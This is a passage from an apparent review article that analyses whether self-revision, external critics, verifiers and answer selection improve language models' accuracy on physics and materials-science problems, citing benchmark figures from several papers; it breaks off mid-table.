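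None of this arithmetic appears in the paper, and the cause of the mismatch is unknown. One possible cause is the answer format. The self-correction prompt asked for revised code and a final number in a LaTeX box, but the scoring software ran the code and read what it printed. A program that didn't print its number would be marked wrong even if the physics was right. But GPT-3.5 had the same prompt and solved only one fewer problem overall, so format can't be the whole explanation. Until someone reruns the experiment, the fall to 23.1% is weak evidence that self-correction damaged GPT-4-turbo's reasoning, and the Self-Refine result is more reliable.

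### What the checklists add

Physics Reasoner works in three stages. The model first lists the known quantities as Python variables and reviews them against a checklist. It then picks relevant formulas from a set of 122, each with a description and definitions of its variables. Finally, it completes the program and reviews it against a second checklist. Some checklist items are specific to a field, such as electricity, where models often confuse Coulomb's constant with the permittivity of free space.

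The paper illustrates the second review with a collision. A particle hits a stationary particle of twice its mass, and the collision loses as much kinetic energy as possible. The model's first program used the formula for an elastic collision, which loses no kinetic energy and would send the first particle backwards at a third of its original speed. The review flagged this formula as unsuitable. In the revised program, the particles stick together and move forwards at a third of the first particle's original speed. The formula set in the model's prompt already contained both formulas.

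Pang and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time for GPT-3.5 on the fund problems. A plain program scored 28.8%. Adding the formula set raised this to 30.1%, then the checklist for variables raised it to 35.2% and the checklist for the solution to 38.4%. The checklists therefore account for 8.3 of the 9.6 points gained, or six of the seven additional problems solved.

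This doesn't show how much of the gain came from the physics in the checklists, since any second look might have helped. A supplementary test comes closer because the generic methods were given the formula set too. They scored 31.5% and 32.9%, four or five problems behind Physics Reasoner. A gap that small could be due to chance, even if Physics Reasoner was right on every problem where the methods' results differed. Some checklist items also concern the output more than the physics, such as whether the program prints the right variable in the required unit. The test used GPT-3.5, which generic revision hadn't harmed on these problems, and there is no similar test for GPT-4-turbo.

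On TheoremQA, which the paper describes as more challenging, generic revision helped GPT-3.5 considerably. A plain program scored 14.5%, the generic methods Self-Refine and self-correction scored 21.4% and 22.1%, and Physics Reasoner scored 26.7%. Each generic method thus achieved more than half of Physics Reasoner's gain over a plain program. The paper doesn't compare any of the methods with a majority vote, although Physics Reasoner takes four steps per problem and a plain program takes one.

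### PhysicsEval

A larger and newer experiment found both gains and losses. *PHYSICSEVAL* (Siddique, Alam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,962 textbook problems with four methods: a single attempt, self-revision, and two methods in which outside models reviewed the answer. In self-revision, the model had to act as a physics professor, outline the relevant principles, check its answer for mistakes and answer again.

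Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution and graded it on six criteria. The weighted total runs from 0 to 100, with 30% for mathematical accuracy, 25% for logic, 20% for formulas and principles, 10% each for completeness and assumptions, and 5% for clarity. Because this score covers the whole solution, it can't be used to calculate how often revision turned a right answer into a wrong one.

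The table gives the change from a single attempt, in points.

| Model | Self-revision: easy | medium | hard | Several reviewers: easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.1 | +3.6 | +0.8 | +3.5 | +2.6 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.2 | +0.7 | −1.1 | +0.7 | +3.3 | −0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.2 | +1.4 | −1.2 | −3.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +10.0 | +5.3 | +3.3 | +10.3 | +7.0 | +7.5 |
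| QwQ-32B | +0.3 | −0.1 | +4.7 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +7.1 |
| o4-mini | −4.1 | −0.9 | −1.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +1.8 |

Self-revision raised nine of the 18 scores (six models at three difficulty levels) and lowered the other nine. The average over the six models rose by about a point at each level, but much of that came from Phi-4. Without Phi-4, the average change was −0.8 points on easy problems, +0.3 on medium ones and +0.4 on hard ones. Llama 4 Maverick's score fell at every level. Siddique and colleagues write that Gemma 3's did too, but their table shows it gaining 0.7 points on medium problems.

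Some of Phi-4's large gains may not reflect better physics. Its first answers scored lower on easy problems (84.4) than on medium ones (86.9), which suggests that some answers lost marks for reasons unrelated to difficulty. After self-revision, it scored higher on easy problems (94.4) than on medium ones (92.2), as expected.

For o4-mini, self-revision lowered the overall score from 85.88 to 84.58, although mathematical accuracy rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.22 out of 5. Completeness fell from 4.56 to 4.40 and clarity from 4.76 to 4.54. After weighting, these three changes explain only about 0.3 of the 1.3 points lost, so the marks for logic, formulas and assumptions must have fallen on balance. Someone who wanted only the final number might still have preferred the revised answers.

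The grading instructions that Siddique and colleagues published with the preprint require Gemini to penalise departures from the reference solution in method, assumptions or interpretation, although some criteria allow a valid alternative. A revised solution that reaches the same result by a different or shorter route could therefore lose marks.

### One outside reviewer or several

In the single-reviewer version, Qwen3-32B listed likely mistakes and the original model tried again with the list. In the other version, three smaller models each made a list, and Qwen3-32B kept only the objections it considered valid. On average, one reviewer raised scores by 1.9 points on easy and medium problems and 1.0 on hard ones. Several reviewers raised them by 2.8 points on easy problems, 2.3 on medium and 2.0 on hard. Siddique and colleagues conclude that the benefit of several reviewers grows with difficulty,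 but the average gain shrinks as problems get harder. They cite Phi-4 and QwQ-32B as examples, which are the two models that gained most on hard problems.

The paper reports significance tests for o4-mini only. With one reviewer, the overall score didn't change (p = 0.996), while completeness and clarity got significantly worse. With several reviewers, the overall score rose from 85.88 to 86.84 (p = 0.04), and mathematical accuracy and the use of formulas also improved significantly. However, the paper includes 14 such tests and doesn't adjust for their number. Under a strict adjustment, only the loss of clarity with one reviewer remains significant.

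Outside review also had an advantage unrelated to the quality of the criticism, because the model rewrote its answer only if the reviewers found a mistake, whereas self-revision rewrote every answer. On mathematical accuracy, where rewriting does less incidental damage, o4-mini reached 4.24 with several reviewers and 4.22 alone. A fairer test would let the model keep its first answer when its own check found nothing wrong.

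Even a process with three reviewers and a filter can fault a correct solution. In the paper's sample of its method, o4-mini had to find the current in a coil from the coil's inductance, its volume and the *average* energy density of its magnetic field. It multiplied average density by volume to get the total energy, and correctly found 17.6 amperes. The reviewers objected that the energy isn't spread uniformly through the coil. That is true but irrelevant, because average density times volume gives the total however the energy is distributed. o4-mini then had to solve the problem again with the objection in its prompt.

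Reviewing seemed to help in *Physics Supernova* (2025), a system of agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested on the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. One of its tools looks for errors in a finished answer and gives feedback. Without this tool, the system scored lower on most of the theory problems, especially the harder ones. However, the test covered only three theory problems, with five runs of each.

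### A larger count from materials science

PhysicsEval's marks don't show how many final answers changed. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) counted these changes in a related subject, materials science. Five models that don't write long reasoning traces each answered 1,025 college-level questions, looked for problems in their answers, and revised them. As in the SciBench experiment, a numerical answer within 5% of the reference counted as right.

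Four of the five models were less accurate with self-revision than with a single attempt. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell the most, from 67.0% to 62.8%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 67.4% to 67.7%. Across all five, revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better. The published accuracies imply that about two thirds of the first answers were right, so revision turned about 10% of right answers wrong and about 14% of wrong answers right. Because right first answers were about twice as common as wrong ones, the second rate had to be about twice the first to keep accuracy from falling, but it was only 1.4 times as high.

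The net loss was 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. The break-even formula predicts this order if the flip rates are similar at each level. The order also conflicts with the idea that generic revision does the most harm on complex problems.

This is stronger evidence than the SciBench experiment because it covers 5,125 answers, compared with 187 problems per model. It supports a weaker version of Pang and colleagues' claim, in which generic revision tends to lower accuracy by a few points rather than the 11 to 24 that GPT-4-turbo lost. Zhang and colleagues attribute 70% of the spoiled answers to models criticising something that was correct. Letting the models run Python code instead of criticising themselves raised accuracy for four of the five and barely changed it for GPT-4.1.

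### Types of physics error

A generic prompt treats all mistakes alike, while most domain-specific methods start from a list of the mistakes that models make. Pang and colleagues had two physics students sort GPT-3.5's errors on the fund problems into three types:

- **Comprehension errors.** The model misreads the problem. In one case it could reverse some of three displacements to get as far away as possible, but it simply added them up.
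- **Knowledge deficiency.** The model doesn't know the physics it needs. Asked for the charge on a cylinder, it multiplied the electric field by a constant and left out the surface area.
- **Knowledge misapplication.** The model knows a formula but uses it wrongly, as in the outer-shell mistake.

The paper reports errors as percentages of all 73 problems, which are converted to counts here. With a plain program, GPT-3.5 made 17 comprehension errors, 20 from missing knowledge and 15 from misapplied knowledge. With Physics Reasoner, it made 15, 18 and 12. Each type fell by two or three problems, though the paper calls the reduction significant for all three. Missing knowledge remained the most common type of error even with 122 formulas available.

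Other papers classify the errors differently. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) separates gaps in knowledge, which include choosing a poor model of the situation, from flaws in reasoning, which include misreading and miscalculation. *PhysElite* (2026), a set of Olympiad-level problems, has six categories. It separates algebra errors from arithmetic errors, and adds solutions that stop too early and wrong inferences from diagrams. Each category needs a different verifier. A program can redo the arithmetic, but it can't detect a misread diagram unless it has its own correct description of the diagram.

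### A separate repair for each type

*Improving Physics Reasoning in Large Language Models Using Mixture of Refinement Agents* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2024) turns such a classification into a revision method. GPT-4o checks a weaker model's solution for misread questions, wrong concepts and wrong calculations. For the last two, it also scores how far into the solution the first mistake occurs. The weaker model then makes the repair. If it misread the question, it is told to reread it. If it used a wrong concept, it queries a physics knowledge base and uses the result. If it made a wrong calculation, it writes and runs code. The software handles the error types in that order and repeats the cycle until GPT-4o finds no errors or a limit is reached.

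On PhysicsQA, a set of 370 high-school problems, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 70.1% for Llama 3 70B and from 54.6% to 70.6% for Gemma 2 27B. Repair rates varied by type.

| Error type on PhysicsQA | Share of Gemma's answers (%) | Repaired (%) | Share of Llama's answers (%) | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 22.2 | 73.3 | 21.1 | 72.6 |
| Wrong concept | 17.1 | 48.7 | 18.9 | 46.9 |
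| Misread question | 2.2 | 62.5 | 1.6 | 66.7 |

(The paper's table of repair rates swaps the labels for concepts and misreadings, while its text has them as above. The text fits the error counts: Gemma misread eight questions and Llama six, and 62.5% and 66.7% are five of eight and four of six.)

Conceptual errors were the hardest to fix, even when the models could consult a knowledge base. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models struggling to work out what to look up.

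If every repair had produced a right answer, accuracy would have risen by about 25 points for each model, but it rose by 16.0 for Gemma and 13.4 for Llama. Some repaired solutions may have contained another mistake, or the procedure may have changed right answers to wrong ones. The paper doesn't report how often right answers became wrong, so we can't tell how much each possibility contributed.

The method also depends on a verifier that is better at physics than the model it helps, so the experiment tests external feedback rather than self-revision. GPT-4o, the verifier, scored 79.5% on PhysicsQA by itself, about nine points more than either model scored with its guidance. Asking GPT-4o for the answers directly would therefore have been more accurate.

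An ordinary program can do the same job on a narrow range of problems. Vo, Le and colleagues (2026), in *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework*, paired a 3-billion-parameter model with a program that extracts the quantities and units from a question, looks up a formula and solves for the answer. The program overrides the model only when its confidence is at least 0.98. On 274 physics questions, it overrode the model 43 times, correcting 26 wrong answers and making two right ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 31.8% to 40.5%.

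That is a wrong-to-right rate of about 14%, the same as for self-correction in materials science. The right-to-wrong rate was about 2%, compared with 10% for self-correction. The models and questions are too different for a close comparison, but the program's advantage seems to be that it rarely interferes with a right answer. This is because its rules didn't cover most of the questions, and it gave no feedback on those.

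### Which errors remain in current models

Checklists based on GPT-3.5's mistakes may suit newer models less well. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) found that conceptual errors dominate among weaker models but are uncommon among stronger ones. The stronger models usually get the physics right but may miscalculate, answer the wrong question, or substitute a familiar textbook result for the one the problem requires.

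Counts from *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, look similar. When models had to reproduce published results, GPT-5.6 Sol got 31 sub-questions wrong. Four errors were conceptual, seven were in calculation, and 20 were answers that left out a required result or argument. Kimi K2.6 made 54 errors, 24 of them conceptual. An answer with several faults counted as conceptual if any of them was, so the count of four for GPT-5.6 Sol is more likely to be too high than too low. For a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, checking that every part of the question has an answer might help more than a reminder about vectors and scalars.

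*CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark in condensed matter physics, recommends that models make other checks as they write a solution, such as whether the units agree, whether energy and other conserved quantities balance, and whether the result behaves sensibly in extreme cases. These checks apply across much of physics and don't require knowing the answer in advance. They would still miss a consistent solution to the wrong question.

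There may be little left for self-revision to fix on ordinary textbook problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade answers to six leading physics benchmarks and found that frontier models now solve well-defined, problem-set-style questions almost perfectly. Much of the apparent shortfall came from faulty questions, reference answers and grading. On one benchmark, correcting these faults raised the score from 61.0% to 87.2%. Faulty reference answers can also make revision look harmful, because a model that changes its answer from the wrong reference answer to the correct one is scored as having made its answer worse.

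## Do selection and critique loops work on advanced physics?

On advanced physics problems, choosing among many answers has usually beaten a single attempt when the method of choosing is good. Critique loops have also raised scores, but in the main experiment on theoretical physics the critic could read the problem's solution. Experiments on critique loops also rarely test whether another fresh attempt would have done as well.

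### Choosing among 50 answers

*Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested selection on TPBench, a set of 57 new problems in high-energy theory and cosmology. The paper used the three hardest levels, which contain graduate and research-level problems. Levels 3 and 5 have 11 problems each and level 4 has 14, so one problem at level 5 changes the score by nine percentage points.

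For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, each ending in a short Python function that software could run and compare with the reference. The researchers compared a majority vote over these solutions with two kinds of verifier. In self-grading, the model judged each distinct solution ten times, and they chose the one with the highest average score. The "SymPy verifier" did the same but also recomputed the steps in SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. They also report oracle selection, which they call "best of N". Separately, they let the model rethink a problem for one, two or four extra rounds, each starting from a summary of its earlier reasoning.

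| Accuracy (%) | Flash, level 3 | Flash, level 4 | Flash, level 5 | Pro, level 4 | Pro, level 5 | o4-mini, level 4 | o4-mini, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 52.5 | 13.1 | 1.5 | 63.3 | 29.3 | 53.0 | 21.1 |
| Four rounds of rethinking | 60.0 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 68.6 | 28.2 | 52.9 | 20.0 |
| Self-grading | 18.2 | 7.1 | 0 | 71.4 | 27.3 | 64.3 | 18.2 |
| Majority vote | 72.7 | 35.7 | 9.1 | 78.6 | 36.4 | 71.4 | 27.3 |
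| SymPy verifier | 81.8 | 57.1 | 9.1 | 71.4 | 54.5 | 71.4 | 36.4 |
| Oracle selection | 90.9 | 85.7 | 18.2 | 85.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 54.5 |

(Flash is Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro is Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

The SymPy verifier's best-known result is for Gemini 2.5 Pro at level 5, where the model solved six problems (54.5%) with the verifier and four (36.4%) with the vote. At level 4, the same model solved ten problems with the verifier and 11 with the vote. Totals across all seven columns are steadier. Out of 86 chances, the SymPy verifier chose a right answer 48 times, the vote 42 times and self-grading 27 times. An oracle would have chosen 60, and single attempts would average about 30. The three models faced many of the same problems, so these are not 86 independent tests.

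Rethinking helped Gemini 2.0 Flash at levels 3 and 4 and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by a few points at level 4. At level 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 26.4% and 28.2% after rethinking, slightly below its single attempts, and o4-mini didn't improve at either level. The prompt was to rethink the problem from the summary and continue, not to look for mistakes, so this tests longer thinking more than criticism.

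### How removing duplicates can hurt selection

At level 3, more than half of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were correct, but self-grading chose a correct answer for only two of the 11 problems. Picking one of the 50 answers to each problem at random would have done better. Gao and colleagues attribute this to low precision, meaning too many of the answers the model approved were wrong. When several answers tied for the top score, the model's choice among them was close to random.

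Another part of the method may have made this worse. Before any grading, software grouped the solutions that gave identical outputs on five test inputs and kept one from each group. This saves work, but it discards the number of solutions in each group, which a majority vote uses.

Suppose, for illustration, that 26 of the 50 answers give the right result and the other 24 are wrong in 24 different ways. A random pick from all 50 is right 52% of the time, and a vote is always right. Removing duplicates leaves 25 candidates, only one of which is right, so a random pick is then right 4% of the time.

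That is hard to make up for, even with a decent grader. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the software picks at random from the accepted answers. The pick is right about 91% of the time when the pool contains all 50 answers, but about 33% of the time when it contains only the 25 distinct ones, because two or three wrong answers usually get through alongside the single right one.

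In practice, wrong answers often repeat, so the actual effect was probably smaller. The SymPy verifier also worked from the reduced pool and still chose correctly for nine of the 11 problems, so a strict enough grader can choose well without the duplicates. But the 18.2% doesn't measure how well Gemini 2.0 Flash can judge its own physics. A fairer test would keep the duplicates, or weight each candidate by the number of solutions that agree with it.

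### What the SymPy verifier checks

The SymPy verifier uses the same model that wrote the solutions, with different instructions and a tool for running code. It works as follows:

1. The model divides the derivation into numbered steps and identifies the main claims and formulas in each.
2. For each calculation, it writes a SymPy script, which the software runs. If the script crashes, the model rewrites it.
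3. It compares the script's output with the result in the solution.
4. It gives the whole solution a 0 or a 1, taking both the calculations and the logic into account.
5. After ten such gradings, the software averages the scores. If several candidates are within 0.05 of the best, the model compares them in pairs, and the one with the most wins becomes the final answer.

At levels 4 and 5, the average solution had about eight steps, and the model wrote a script for 83% of them. Nearly a third of the problems went to the pairwise comparison.

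In one example from the paper, the task is to calculate how strongly a simulated field of dark-matter halos responds to the density of the underlying matter. The solution gives one integral a factor of σ², where σ measures the spread of the density, but evaluating the integral with SymPy gives a factor of σ. This error makes the final formula wrong, and a unit check would have missed it because σ has no units in this problem.

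SymPy handles ordinary algebra, derivatives and standard integrals well. It can only partly check approximations and limits, and it has no general way to check the tensor calculations of general relativity or the path integrals of quantum field theory. The verifier sometimes gave a correct solution a lower score because it couldn't confirm an advanced step.

It also misses some errors of physics. A second example concerns particles created as the universe expands. The solution has one formula for the expansion before a certain moment and another for after it, but it applies the "before" formula at a point after that moment. The verifier approved that choice and rejected the solution only because a later integral was missing a factor. Even there, SymPy hadn't done the integration. The model had typed in its own result and used SymPy only to extract the imaginary part. The verdict was correct,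 but restoring the missing factor would still leave a wrong answer. The outer-shell mistake was of the same kind.

It isn't clear how much of the verifier's success comes from SymPy. Gao and colleagues point out that the model also rereads each step, which could help without any code, and they don't test step-by-step grading on its own. The method also takes much more computation than a vote. With 25 distinct candidates, grading each one's eight steps ten times means about 2,000 step checks per problem, while a vote needs only the 50 answers. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, both methods improved with more samples but were levelling off by 50, so extra samples alone might not have closed the gap. A vote with the same total computation would still be a better comparison.

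### Is the pattern different in mathematics?

Gao and colleagues ran the same methods on 20 hard problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a single attempt scored 71.6%, self-grading scored 60%, and the vote and the SymPy verifier each scored 80%. The samples included at least one right answer to every problem. They suggest that symbolic checking may matter more in theoretical physics, where the calculations are more complicated.

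The other model's results don't fit that explanation. Gemini 2.0 scored 11.4% with a single attempt, 15% with the vote, 20% with self-grading and 25% with the SymPy verifier. The SymPy verifier beat the vote by two problems, the same margin as for Gemini 2.5 Pro at level 5 of TPBench. The two methods also tied in some of the physics results. With so few problems, the experiment is better evidence that self-grading is unreliable than that physics and mathematics need different verifiers.

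### A critic that can read the solution

*When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) studies revision instead of selection. In the paper's system, SCALAR, one model attempts a problem, a second criticises the attempt, and a third scores it from 0 to 100 against a reference solution. The loop stops when the answer passes, when the score stops changing, or after four or five attempts.

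The researchers chose three textbook problems. The first is to calculate how a quantum field at one point correlates with the field at another when the points are too far apart for light to connect them. The second is to calculate the lifetime of a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones. The third, from string theory, is to find how certain operators behave when distances are rescaled. The researchers ran each of three model settings 900 times, 300 times per problem.

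| Model attempting the problem | Critic | Particle lifetime (% of runs passing) | Field correlation | String theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 70B | 90.7 | 64.7 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 70B | 54.3 | 69.0 | 34.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6 | 88.0 | 30.9 |

Over the dialogues, the 70-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 67.3 on its first attempt to 80.7 on its last. The 8-billion-parameter model gained nearly as much and finished at 76.6. QwQ-32B, an open model that served as the common judge, assigned these scores. Results can depend heavily on the judge. On the string theory problem, QwQ-32B passed 31% of Haiku's runs, while Claude Sonnet passed about 1%.

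The gains are weak evidence of what a critic could do on an unsolved problem, because this critic was given the reference solution and told not to reveal it. Niarchos and colleagues compare the set-up to supervised tutoring. The judge also had the solution and stopped the loop as soon as an answer passed, which protected right answers from revision, as in the early studies of self-correction.

The paper also concludes that the improvement "requires the iterative structure", but no condition let the model try again without criticism. Repeated attempts with a reliable judge can produce high pass rates even without criticism. On the string theory problem, the larger DeepSeek model passed in 41.7% of runs, with up to four attempts in each. Four independent attempts would reach that rate if each had a 13% chance of passing.

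The same doubt applies to the paper's analysis of when dialogues get stuck. On the string theory problem, attempts by both DeepSeek models tended to improve when they scored below about 63 but not when they scored near it. Niarchos and colleagues treat this as a bottleneck that a larger model doesn't remove. But independent attempts with an average score of 63 would show a similar pattern, because scores tend to move back toward the average after an unusually low or high one. Telling the two explanations apart would require a comparison with attempts made without criticism.

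### Does the tone of the criticism matter?

The critic was instructed to be adversarial, strict, lenient or pedagogical (asking leading questions), or was given no instruction about tone. The effect of tone depended on the models.

The critic's tone clearly affected Haiku's average score across all turns of a dialogue on the two quantum field theory problems (p = 0.0009). Haiku scored above average with pedagogical, lenient and uninstructed critics, and below average with strict and adversarial ones. But tone had no significant effect on how often Haiku reached a passing answer (p = 0.27). For the two DeepSeek models, it had no significant effect on either measure.

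The researchers also varied the instructions for the model attempting the problem, for example by telling it that it was an expert in theoretical physics or a student. For the larger DeepSeek model, the averages for the 12 personas differed by less than five points, no more than chance would produce. Someone designing a critique loop would therefore do better to improve the critic's knowledge than to adjust its tone, although a harsh tone seems worth avoiding.

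### A process reward model trained on physics

Most process reward models are trained on mathematics. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysPRM*, trained one on physics, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each step of a solution, PhysPRM generates a short critique and a verdict, and labels the type of any error. The four types are misapplied laws, mistakes in describing the system (such as omitting a force), mistakes in describing how the system changes, and calculation errors.

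The paper illustrates this with an object that barely reaches the top of a vertical circular track. The solver sets its speed there to zero. An object that slow would already have fallen off the track, and the correct condition is v² = gR, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the track's radius. Rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

To create the training data, several models wrote solutions to about 12,500 problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the steps, given the reference solutions. To reduce false alarms, Dong and colleagues had a model continue the solution four times from each step labelled wrong, and kept the label only if no continuation reached the right answer.

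Having the verifier write a critique helped most. The researchers used an F1 score to measure how well different versions of the verifier told right steps from wrong ones on three sets of problems. A version that gave only verdicts averaged 65. Adding a list of physics error types without a critique lowered the average to 64, adding a critique without the list raised it to 84, and adding both raised it to 90. The list therefore helped only when the verifier first reasoned about the step.

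On the full test, PhysPRM scored 89.0 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a scorer trained on mathematics, scored 76.8. Some of PhysPRM's lead may come from the test itself, since the same procedure produced its training labels and the first draft of the test labels, which people then checked. Models not trained as scorers did much worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 60.7, where guessing would score 50. The same model's self-grading failed on TPBench, and its weakness at judging physics steps supports Gao and colleagues' explanation.

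### Selection and revision with the same verifier

In the selection test, eight models each wrote eight solutions per problem. The software gave priority to solutions in which PhysPRM approved every step, then chose the one with the highest average confidence. Compared with single attempts, selection raised average accuracy across seven physics benchmarks by 4.4 to 8.9 points, depending on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 5.2 points, starting from 63.8%.

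Scorers often lose accuracy on unfamiliar material, but PhysPRM also improved results on two benchmarks that weren't among its training sources. The average gain was about seven points on condensed matter problems and eight on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. The paper doesn't compare PhysPRM with a majority vote over the same eight solutions, so it is hard to say how much of the gain needs a trained verifier. On TPBench, a vote without a verifier gained between 6 and 23 points over single attempts, though with 50 samples instead of eight.

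PhysPRM can also act as a critic by identifying the first wrong step, after which the original model rewrites its solution. Dong and colleagues compared it with two other critics over three rounds, on three benchmarks with 908 problems in total. The last row of this table comes from the selection experiment and covers the same benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
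| No revision | 22.7 | 52.9 |
| Revision, model as its own critic | 26.3 | 54.4 |
| Revision, Gemini 2.5 Flash as critic | 31.8 | 58.5 |
| Revision, PhysPRM as critic | 35.0 | 61.1 |
| Best-of-8 selection with PhysPRM | 32.4 | 60.6 |

Self-revision raised both models' accuracy here and didn't lower it on any of the three benchmarks. This counts against the view that generic criticism usually harms answers to physics problems. The prompt may have helped, because it asked for a verdict on each step and allowed the critic to approve, whereas the Self-Refine prompt in *Physics Reasoner* stated that there was an error.

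An outside critic helped more. Revision with PhysPRM as the critic gained an average of 10.3 points over no revision. PhysPRM beat Gemini 2.5 Flash as a critic by 2.9 points, though the paper's summary could give the impression that this lead was 10.3 points. The smaller lead is still a good result for a small model whose training labels came from Gemini. Gemini had the reference solutions when it wrote those labels but not when it acted as a critic, which may explain why the smaller model did better.

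Revision with PhysPRM also did slightly better than best-of-8 selection with PhysPRM, even though it produced at most four solutions per problem. This is one of the better results for a critique loop in physics, because PhysPRM, unlike SCALAR's critic, had no access to the correct solution. It would be more convincing with a control in which the model started over whenever PhysPRM rejected its answer. PhysPRM is also slow, taking about 15.6 seconds per step, compared with half a second for the mathematics scorer.

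### Systems for the Physics Olympiad

The 2025 theory paper of the International Physics Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, had three long problems worth ten points each. Several groups have used it to test systems that add tools and checks to a language model. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) reports that an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got full marks in all five runs. In *P1-VL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined their own open model with PhysicsMinions, a framework of cooperating agents. *Physics Supernova* used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

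| System | Model alone (points) | Full system (points) | Type of checking | What the comparison removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's agent | – | 30.0 | Generic | Nothing |
| *Physics Supernova* | 21.4 | 23.5 | Physics-oriented | The reviewer alone, or the image tool alone |
| P1-VL with PhysicsMinions | 21.0 | 22.1 | Physics-specific and generic | The whole framework |

(P1-VL's scores are out of 29.4.)

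Huang's agent checks its work by comparing solutions. On the hardest problem, it wrote four solutions to each sub-question. It read two of them, looked for errors and wrote a corrected solution, then did the same with the other two. Finally, it merged the two corrected solutions, using instructions that contain no physics. On the other two problems, the agent started from two solutions and used Python code to take measurements from the figures, repeating each measurement three times and keeping the median.

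Merging two solutions corrected a sign error whenever only one of them had it. On each of two linked sub-questions, five of the 20 unmerged solutions had an extra minus sign. The correct force pushes a mass away from the centre, but the extra sign makes the force pull the mass back, as a spring would. Huang suspects that the model had seen too many examples of springs in training.

Huang's explanation is that it is easier to find the faulty solution in a conflicting pair than to decide whether a single solution is wrong. If that holds, merging can do better than voting. Suppose each of four solutions has a 25% chance of the sign error and merging always settles a conflict correctly. The final answer is then wrong only if all four solutions are wrong, which happens 0.4% of the time. In a vote, the right sign would win a clear majority only 74% of the time.

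The perfect score calls for some caution. Huang acknowledges that the model's training data may have included the problems, since the model came out seven months after the exam. Huang also corrected mistakes in the exam's figures and official solutions before grading. There is no full run of the same model without merging, so the error counts are the only evidence of how many points the checking added.

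*Physics Supernova* has the cleanest test of the three. Removing its reviewing tool, which checks for results that make no physical sense, lowered the average score from 23.5 to 22.4. Removing only the image tool lowered it to 22.8. The 1.1-point drop without the reviewer is about two and a half times the standard error, so it is probably real. But the test doesn't compare the physics-oriented reviewer with a generic one, or with using the same amount of computation for another attempt.

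PhysicsMinions has one component that turns diagrams into symbolic descriptions, a second that writes and refines solutions, and a third that reviews them with a physics verifier and a general one. Across 13 olympiad exams from 2024 and 2025, it raised the P1-VL model's average score from 39.3 to 40.9 points out of a possible 52.9, though scores fell slightly on two of the exams. The comparison only covers P1-VL with and without the whole framework, so the gain could come from the review, the extra attempts or the better reading of diagrams.

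Differences in grading are about as large as these effects. In the *Physics Supernova* experiment, human graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro alone 21.4 points. Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same model on the same exam, and it scored 22.7. Another multi-agent system, *SciAgent* (2025), scored 25.0 with separate agents for modelling, solving and verification, but its total score doesn't show how much the verification agent added.

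A better base model has raised scores at least as much as these frameworks have. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 25.2 on the 2025 exam with no added checks, 2.5 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Physics Supernova*'s tools added 2.1 points to the older model's score, and PhysicsMinions added 1.1 to P1-VL's. But Gemini 3 Pro came out after the exam, so some of its lead may be because the problems were in its training data.

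## Why can checking turn right answers into wrong ones?

Checking turns a right answer into a wrong one when it flags an error that isn't there and the model acts on it, or when the model introduces an error while rewriting, even without a false alarm. Some of the causes researchers have proposed explain this, while others explain only why wrong answers stay wrong. Failing to fix wrong answers doesn't make right ones wrong, but it leaves fewer corrections to offset the right answers lost to checking.

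### Errors the model can't find

One explanation is that models can repair mistakes but can't find them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the tasks, people without special training marked the first mistake in each solution, and they almost always agreed. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none only 53% of the time.

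To test whether PaLM 2 could repair its mistakes, the researchers gave the software the location of the first one. The software deleted that step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 write a different step and finish the solution. As a control, the researchers repeated this with a randomly chosen step.

| Task | True location: right answers spoiled (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Random location: right answers spoiled (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) |
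|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.1 | 23.5 | 15.6 | 11.8 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 6.7 | 43.9 | 6.7 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 11.4 | 36.9 | 13.3 | 21.6 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0 | 18.0 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
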